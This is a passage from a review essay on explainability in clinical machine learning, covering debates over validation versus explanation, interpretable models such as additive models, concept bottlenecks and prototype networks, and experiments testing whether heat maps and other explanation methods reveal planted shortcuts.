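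They also suggest letting users run the model again with different inputs. The doctor in the sepsis example could enter a normal lactate result and see the risk fall to 10%. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation, but it comes from the model itself and not from an imitation of it. It would be harder with an X-ray, because a doctor can't change an image as easily as a lab result.

Finally, hospitals have to keep testing the models they already use, because a new scanner or a change in admissions can make an old validation study misleading. Ghassemi also warned that a new disease could spread faster than developers update their models. London proposed regular audits of accuracy after deployment.

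Similar advice appears in individual specialties. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of AI for detecting a cancer of the gullet, recommends checking heat maps against experts' outlines of the lesion and testing whether they stay stable when the image changes slightly. But it says interpretability should never replace prospective clinical validation, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive.

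### Why a model is harder to test than a drug

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls London's position "reliabilism" and argues that test results transfer to new hospitals less well for models than for drugs. A drug trial tests one substance in human bodies, which work in much the same way from one hospital to another. A diagnostic model's performance also depends on the camera, the labelling and the mix of patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews arguments on both sides, including the objection to London that a model's performance can change severely even between hospitals in the same city. London could answer that patients in drug trials often differ from those in ordinary clinics too, and that this is why he wants tests at many sites. But drug researchers can at least specify which patients their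 results apply to, while it is much harder to list every property of an image that might affect a neural network.

More data won't necessarily solve the problem, because the validation data can contain the same shortcut as the training data, as with chest drains. Developers could try to remove such cues from the images, but Grote thinks there are usually too many to remove them all. Experiments are needed to determine how often external tests miss shortcuts.

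Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reply to Ghassemi and London in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*. They argue that a hospital can have both validation and explanation. Because trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol unrepresentative patients, they think developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before running one. They say developers already discard most models this way, but give no figures. They also think AI should be compared with radiography machines rather than drugs. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate these machines, because someone has to understand how the equipment can fail.

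They reply that the heat-map argument applies mostly to images. A single pixel has no medical meaning, but a glucose level does, so a doctor can judge whether it made sense for the model to use it. This fairly limits what the lung example shows, but it does not answer Babic and colleagues, because in the sepsis case the doctor understood lactate and the explanation still misrepresented how the model used it.

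### When the doctor and the model disagree

A clinician has to decide about one patient using test results that describe a group. Grote points out that without knowing what a model relied on, the clinician can't easily tell when to override it. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 patients, they would disagree on 26, and the model would be right on 18 of those. Always following the model is therefore better than always following the doctor, but it gives the wrong answer for the other eight patients.

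Even after excellent validation, an explanation that helped the doctor recognise those eight would be worth having. But a heat map may not provide that help, and a misleading one could make the doctor overrule the model in some of the 18. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out which happens more often.

### Verification by experts

In February 2026, Ghassemi and almost 50 co-authors restated the case more broadly in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026). They want experts in each field to verify and certify AI systems, using standard tests, review panels and records of how accurate the predictions turn out to be. Patients already take medicines they don't understand because they trust their doctors and pharmacists, and they think people could rely on certified AI in the same way. The paper gives paracetamol as another drug that doctors used safely for decades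 without fully understanding its mechanism.

Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of an image influenced a model's output, without explaining why. For example, a radiologist may have found a lesion on a mammogram and be deciding whether to order a biopsy. A high-quality heat map highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help with the decision.

The paper goes further than its 2021 predecessor by arguing that post hoc explanation is paradoxical. If a second model matched the first completely, the first would not be a black box and would need no explanation. If it doesn't match, the difference needs its own explanation, and so on without end. This argument seems too strong. An explanation can leave out almost everything about a network and still correctly answer a narrow question, such as whether a marker raises the score. DeGrave and colleagues answered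 that question by swapping markers between X-rays, without a second model of the classifier.

Afroogh and colleagues want developers to keep using the tools to find faults in models, a practice they call "model-centered interpretability", but they object to presenting the results to users as reasons for a decision.

Their alternative is easier to apply to some tasks than to others. A radiologist can verify a pneumonia diagnosis by reading the film, although the model would save little work if the radiologist did this every time. A doctor can't check a sepsis forecast this way, because the patient may not be ill yet. The doctor has to rely on the model's record with earlier patients and on whatever is known about how this patient differs from them.

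## The case for models that are interpretable by construction

The critics in the previous section would test a black box thoroughly and then use it. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) that hospitals and courts should instead use models whose own computation people can read. Rudin also disputes the usual objection that such models are less accurate.

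### An explanation that always matched the model

Before Babic and colleagues, Rudin argued that an explanation matching the black box for every patient could replace it. So if a hospital still needs both, the explanation must be wrong for some patients. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

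Even an imitation with nearly identical outputs can use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, an explanation could attribute a pneumonia score to the patient's ward when the classifier had detected the ward's scanner. This objection does not apply to experiments on the black box itself.

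### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

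The warning came from a less accurate model in the same project, a set of readable if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered the risk.

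The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they were more worried about patterns that no rule had revealed. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

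Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. Where hospitals send asthma patients to intensive care, a model that rates them as low risk correctly predicts their outcomes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that such a model achieves high accuracy on the test set. It would suit a health insurer, but it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. A trial in which the model decided who was admitted might have exposed the fault, but it would have put patients at risk.

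### Reading and editing one term

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each. They trained a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, so the left side is the log odds. β₀ is a baseline, xⱼ is the value of one input, such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that converts this value into a contribution to the log odds. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ adds a contribution for a combination of two inputs, such as age and cancer. The training program fits the single-input curves first, then adds the pairs that best account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pairs.

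The model only adds up these terms, so a complete set of graphs shows the whole computation. In the sepsis example from the previous section, the explanation split the joint effect of lactate and heart rate into two contributions. An additive model can include a term for the joint effect itself.

A clinician can read the age graph directly. Age contributes −0.27 up to age 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. The asthma graph has only two values, and the one for patients with asthma is below zero. The clinician can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

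Suppose a 45-year-old patient has asthma, which contributes −0.5, and the terms other than age and asthma add up to +0.3. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, close to the death rate in the study.

| | As learned | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
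| Other terms | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Log odds of death | −2.67 | −2.17 | −1.67 |
| Risk of death | 6.5% | 10.2% | 15.8% |

If the hospital admits patients with a risk of at least 10%, this patient would be admitted after either edit. The +0.50 has to come from medical judgment, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. Deleting the term is safer than retraining without asthma as an input, because retraining could shift some of asthma's effect onto related inputs such as wheezing.

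The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana believes that the old neural network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rules about them. An odd shape in the heart-rate graph led the team to discover that the data had no values between 40 and 120, because normal heart rates had all been entered as zero.

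The team's second model, which predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will check that many graphs carefully. For each patient, the team sorted the terms by their contribution and showed the top six. This is still a faithful account of the prediction, but a harmful pattern could go unnoticed among the other terms.

### Concept bottleneck models

Because single pixels have no medical meaning, an image model needs a readable step between the pixels and the diagnosis. In a concept bottleneck model, that step is the list of named findings. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two stages as

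ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g converts image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f converts the list, without seeing the image, into a prediction ŷ. On knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the final output was the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. Developers can train g and f separately, or train them jointly to minimise

L(ŷ, y) + λ Σ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

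The first part penalises errors in the severity y, and the second penalises errors in each concept cⱼ. λ sets how much weight the concept errors get relative to the severity errors.

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct its score, and f will recalculate the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the ones radiologists had recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologist used the system, so the result shows only what accurate corrections could achieve.

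The list of findings is readable, but g is still an ordinary deep network, so nobody can see how it detects a bone spur. In the knee model, f was also a neural network, though a small one.

### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score can also carry information about something other than its concept. Suppose a model scores "fluid around the lung" as 0.62 on films from hospital A and 0.58 on films from hospital B, and f adds 50 × (score − 0.60) to the log odds of pneumonia. If nothing else contributes, films from hospital A get a probability of 73% and films from hospital B get 27%. A doctor whose screen shows one decimal place sees 0.6 for both and can't tell from the scores that the model has used the hospital as a shortcut.

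Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the diagnosis as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept, C is whether the concept is really present, and Y is the diagnosis. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a measure for each kind.

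Koh and colleagues trained one of their knee models with λ set to only 0.01, which put little weight on getting the concepts right. Replacing the model's concept scores with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse, as if its own scores had carried information beyond the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. A list of concepts rarely includes everything that matters for a diagnosis, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when someone replaces all its concept scores with the true ones. That may satisfy a doctor who wants to correct a finding, but it is less useful to an auditor, because the extra information could still identify the hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a concern but considers them a general weakness of neural networks.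 Even so, developers still need to audit a model that has a bottleneck.

### Prototype models

Another kind of image model compares parts of an image with stored examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the design, called ProtoPNet, and Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted it to breast masses on mammograms. Their network describes each of 196 patches of the image as a list of numbers z, and compares it with the list p for each stored example, or prototype:

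s = ln((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where d = ‖z − p‖²

The distance d is zero for a perfect match, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity s is 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.11 at a distance of 9. The model averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype, then uses a weighted sum of these averages to score three types of margin: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (spiky, a warning sign of cancer). A final formula converts the margin scores into the log odds of malignancy:

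(−16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated − 155) / 100

Each extra point for a spiculated margin adds 0.06 to the log odds. Every prototype comes from a real training image, so the radiologist can see which patch matched which example and how much the match counted.

When Barnett and colleagues first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms, it had high validation accuracy but relied on parts of the image with no medical relevance. Its readable design had not prevented shortcuts, though it did show which parts of the image the model used. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of 30 images, and the team added a training penalty for prototypes that responded elsewhere. In the final model, 94% of the most strongly activated area was inside the lesion, compared with 51% for the original design. Only 41% of that area in the final model was on the specific parts of the margin the radiologist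 had marked.

Like heat maps, prototypes don't show which visual features matter to the model. Two patches may match because of their spikes, brightness or grain, and the model compares them using numbers that a deep network produces. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several patches for each prototype so that people can look for what they have in common. Radiologists may also find the examples unconvincing. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated the prototypes of a model for three-dimensional mammograms and generally found the benign ones more clinically meaningful than the malignant ones.

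### The disputed cost in accuracy

London warned of a "lethal prejudice" on the assumption that interpretable models miss cases that black boxes catch. Rudin calls the idea that accuracy must be traded for interpretability "a myth". The studies above compare the accuracy of the two kinds of model, and one of them tests concept bottlenecks on photographs of birds.

| Task and measure | Readable model | Black box |
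| --- | --- | --- |
| Death from pneumonia, AUC | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days, AUC | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Severity of knee arthritis, error in grades | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Type of breast-mass margin, AUC | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Malignancy of breast mass, AUC | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Bird species, wrong answers | 19.9% | 17.5% |

For patient records, the readable models were almost as accurate as the black boxes. The black boxes in the first two rows are boosted trees, but the 1990s neural networks had also beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That would put them roughly level with the additive model. Rudin's theory is that a limited dataset often allows many different models to be almost equally accurate, and the larger and more varied that set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. The theory is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee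 that such a model exists for a particular task or that developers can find it.

The results for images are less clear. When comparing a malignant mass with a benign one, the black box gave the malignant mass the higher score in about three more of every 100 pairs than the interpretable model did. But the test had only 75 images, too few to establish a difference that small. Barnett and colleagues also suggest that the black box may have inferred patients' ages from the density of their breast tissue. If so, part of its lead came from information a doctor already has. All the images came from one health system, so the study can't show which model would do better elsewhere.

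The bird result depends on how strictly the model has to keep to its concepts. The 19.9% error comes from joint training, which lets the model adjust its concept scores to improve the final prediction. When Koh and colleagues trained the two stages separately, the error rose to 24.0%. A developer can apparently recover some accuracy by letting the scores match their named concepts less closely.

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) says that the challenge of matching black boxes with truly interpretable models "remains unresolved". *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that bottlenecks often reduce accuracy. Some developers compensate with a side channel that lets extra information bypass the concepts, but then the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. The paper's alternative is to train the bottleneck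 with help from a black box. However, *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains a bottleneck to match a black box, warns that the bottleneck may reproduce the black box's shortcuts.

*IP-CRR* (2025) describes a readable model that outperformed a black box at classifying the text of chest X-ray reports, rather than the images. It classifies each report from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart is at the upper limit of normal size. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was higher than those of concept bottlenecks and the language model Flan-T5-large. The result fits Rudin's view that readable models do well when the inputs already have meaning. However, Flan-T5-large dates from 2022 and is a weak baseline by current standards.

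Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For medical images, the weaker rule seems better supported, and it would produce the missing comparisons. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) treats as an open question whether developers can add this kind of explanation without losing performance on tasks such as outlining a tumour.

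### The work of labelling concepts

Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take much more effort to build. A concept bottleneck normally needs a label for every concept in every training image. Koh and colleagues had labels for ten concepts because radiologists had already recorded them for the knee study. The labels may offset some of the effort of collecting them, since their bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard model. But a hospital starting from unlabelled X-rays would have to pay experts to label them.

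Even with labels, a model may not predict the concepts well. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.80 across 11 concepts, so a doctor who reads the predicted concepts will regularly find mistakes.

Software can now suggest and name the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than black boxes, and that the software may lack the concepts of a specialised field. In *AnyBottle*, an automated agent chose the names with no human check required, and the paper recommends that people review the names before using the model for important decisions. Other researchers leave the black box as it is and try to name its internal features, for example with sparse autoencoders.

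### Simplicity as a guide

Grote considers interpretability by design more promising than post hoc explanation or reliance on testing alone, although his title warns of "the allure of simplicity". He judges all three by whether they help models work for new patients and help clinicians make good decisions with those models. By that standard, a model's simplicity is an advantage only if it helps with one of these aims.

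In the pneumonia study, Caruana and colleagues replaced their detailed curves with smoother ones. The graphs became simpler, but the model lost accuracy and missed some of the detail. The detailed graphs, however, were not easy to interpret. For example, the risk of death jumped at about age 86, which could mean that doctors treat the oldest patients differently, or could be an accident of the data. The team warns against reading any of the curves as cause and effect.

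The logistic regression model of the 1990s was even simpler, and it had learned the same dangerous pattern about asthma. To correct the model, someone had to look at its weight for asthma and know enough medicine to see that the weight was wrong.

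## Do explanation methods reveal the shortcuts a model uses?

Caruana's clinician could find and change the weight for asthma, but nobody can read a DenseNet-121 that way. Anyone who audits a black box depends on a separate explanation method and on its faithfulness, which is how closely its explanations match what the model computes. Measuring faithfulness directly would require knowing what the model computes, so researchers have instead checked whether heat maps change when the model changes and whether they mark the disease. The hardest test is to plant a shortcut in a model and see whether the explanations reveal it to someone who doesn't know it is there.

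### Scrambling the model

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this using a network that recognises objects in photographs. They made heat maps of its predictions, then replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Randomising every layer removes everything the network learned, so if its map of a bird still looks the same, the map cannot have shown what the trained network had learned.

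Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but Guided Backprop maps hardly did. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that produces crisp, attractive outlines by discarding negative values as it works back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the marker in the corner, and a viewer might well believe that the classifier was using them.

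Scrambling the top layers was enough to randomise which pixels Integrated Gradients counted for the prediction and which against it, but the outline of the bird remained visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the brightness of the pixel (when the reference image is black). Suppose a model takes a weighted sum of two pixels, a bright marker with a value of 1 and a dark patch of lung with a value of 0.05. The trained weights are 4 and 1, so the map gives the marker 4 and the lung 0.05. Scrambling changes the weights to −1 and 2, and the map now gives −1 and 0.1. The lung has the larger weight, but the marker still dominates the map because it is bright. Expected Gradients, which the COVID-19 audit used, multiplies by the difference between the film and a reference film, so it could have the same problem with a bright metal marker.

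Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. A large network can memorise these labels for its training images, but it learns no real connection between images and labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method's maps of CT scans look the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, they can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check too. Guided Backprop's maps of handwritten digits changed, but they still highlighted most of the digit, which a viewer could easily accept as a sensible explanation.

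The results of sanity checks depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, so according to the paper these checks give no reason to prefer either. If a picture has only one object, a trained network and one with random weights may both produce maps of that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence against the method.

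Passing is also a low bar. A map that changes when the model changes could still be wrong about both versions.

### Marking the disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays and added other tests. They compared eight methods on two public collections, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around areas of pneumonia. To measure how well a map located the disease, they treated each pixel's importance as a score for whether the pixel lay inside the outline or box.

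Most pixels lie outside the area marked as diseased, so the area under the ROC curve would be high even for a poor map. The study therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores about the fraction of the image that is diseased.

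They compared the maps with a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and with an "average mask" made by averaging the areas marked for all the earlier patients. The average mask is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the particular film being examined.

| What marks the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to locate it | 0.404 | 0.596 |
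| XRAI, the best heat map | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that significantly outperformed the average mask on either task. It then failed the scrambling test on both. Its maps of a fully scrambled network resembled the original maps more than the maps of two different patients resembled each other. (They did mark the disease less well than the original maps, so training had made some difference.)

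Guided Backprop, which failed in 2018, passed on both sets of chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark, under which scrambling the network only had to change a patient's map as much as that map differed from another patient's. Chest X-rays look much alike, and their maps may too, which would make the test easier to pass. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a method that passed on photographs will pass on X-rays, or the reverse.

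Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a later study by Saporta, Lungren, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2022), which compared seven methods with radiologists across ten conditions. All seven located the disease less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

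These results matter most to a doctor who takes the red patch to be the site of the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants the location should use a network trained to find it. The results are weaker evidence about faithfulness because, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge, either the map or the model can cause a low score. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a perfectly faithful map will highlight the drain and score badly, since much of the drain may lie outside the marked area. A map that highlights the drain would still be very useful to an auditor, provided it was faithful.

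### Planting a hospital tag

To check whether an explanation map correctly shows what a model relies on, researchers need a model whose shortcut they chose. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-ray. They ask whether explanations would alert her to this.

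They trained models on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying a dog's breed. In each task, they added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, the tag might appear on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class and on no others.

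They confirmed that a model used the signal by calculating its spurious score:

P(f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the class that the model assigns to image x, and j is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a model classifies 150 of 200 untagged hand X-rays as something other than pre-puberty. The researchers paste the tag onto those 150, and the model then classifies 135 of them as pre-puberty. Its score is 135/150, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all the signals and classes were below 0.1. A normal model would reclassify fewer than 15 of the 150 X-rays as pre-puberty.

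These shortcuts are very strong. In the COVID-19 audit, by comparison, swapping a marker changed the log odds substantially, but none of the reported edits would have changed a diagnosis at a 50% threshold. If explanations can't reveal a tag that overrides nearly everything else in the image, they are unlikely to reveal a marker that is one cue among several.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

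The team then compared heat maps from spurious and normal models, using an index of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
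- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' maps of an image without the signal. This is what an auditor who doesn't know about the tag would probably be looking at. A high value is bad, because the spurious model's map looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model's map would arouse the same suspicion. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the signal.

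The hand X-rays gave these averages.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
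| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.)

The maps were fairly good at highlighting a visible tag but bad at highlighting blur. The pattern was the same for the knee X-rays, with known-signal values of 0.47 to 0.76 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.31 for blur. Even an ideal map for blur would only highlight the whole background, and the auditor would still have to work out what was wrong with it.

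A heat map can highlight a tag that the model hardly uses, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model depends on it. With plain gradients, the spurious model's maps of tagged hands had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map of the tag. The normal model's maps scored 0.56, even though the tag hardly ever changed that model's answer. In the dog photographs, the normal model's maps scored higher than the spurious model's, at 0.76 against 0.71.

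Some of these false alarms may be partly correct. The spurious score counts only images whose predicted class changes, so a model could be labeled normal even if the tag shifts its log odds. By that definition, the marker swaps in the COVID-19 audit would not count. But this is unlikely to explain why a normal model's maps would match the ideal map better than a spurious model's.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But on their own scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the two models' maps of an ordinary hand must have differed quite a lot. They give no comparison between two normal models. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same chest X-rays, the two networks' SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of only 0.18 for collapsed lungs and 0.27 for pneumonia, so the differences in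 the hand X-rays may be ordinary variation between training runs. The engineer in the example has no second model to compare hers with, so she would probably not notice anything either way.

### Concepts and training examples

The team also tested TCAV, a concept method that measures how strongly a model's output responds to a feature the auditor has chosen and illustrated with example images. When the team tested for a tag or a stripe, TCAV identified the models that relied on it and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It did not detect reliance on blur, even when the team tested for blur.

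An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to collect images of tags. She would test medical concepts instead, such as the wrist and the finger joints that radiologists examine to judge a child's age. For those concepts, the team found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction, had the same limitation. When the team explained a prediction for a tagged hand, the most influential training images also tended to have tags. This helps only if the auditor chooses a tagged hand and then notices what those images have in common.

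One popular measure of the quality of such explanations is the fraction of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the image being explained. This measure even improved in the spurious models. A model that groups images by their tags could easily score well, since every tagged image in its training data belongs to one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure can give false confidence in a faulty model.

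### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The similarity index only approximates how a person would judge a map, so the team also asked 200 people to assess models that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a planted signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

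| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that nobody in the unwarned group clearly rejected a spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores gave a median rating below the midpoint. Their conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep faulty models out of use, because people can still use a model they rated 3.

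But the explanations did have some effect. People who had not been warned gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they still rated the normal models 4, so they had not just become more cautious about every model. With influential training images, they may have, because they rated the normal models 3 as well. A one-point drop might be enough to make a careful developer look further, although medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure.

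Thirty of the participants were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. None were clinicians auditing medical images. A radiologist who knows that a tag is irrelevant to bone age might be quicker to object to a model that relies on it. But most people have a good idea of what distinguishes a pug from a Great Pyrenees, and the cues in an X-ray are much less obvious.

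### A detector that has seen clean models

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, a detector that predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious model or a clean one.

For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious networks and 100 clean ones from different random starting points. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

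The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from spurious models, the lowest average loss that any detector can achieve is

1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, a measure of how far they differ, in bits. If spurious and clean models produce the same range of explanations, D is 0 and the detector can only toss a coin. If the two sets never overlap, D is 1 and a perfect detector makes no mistakes. The real detectors were not good enough for their loss to give a reliable estimate of D, which is why the score uses accuracy.

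The experiments used simple computer-generated shapes, not medical images. The ranges below cover the three signals.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concept scores | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The most surprising results came from images with no planted signal, from a class that had never had one. A person sees nothing suspicious in those heat maps, but the detector still identified the spurious models at least 98% of the time for the three-dimensional shapes and 59% to 69% of the time for the flat ones. A shortcut in one class had apparently affected how the network processed the others.

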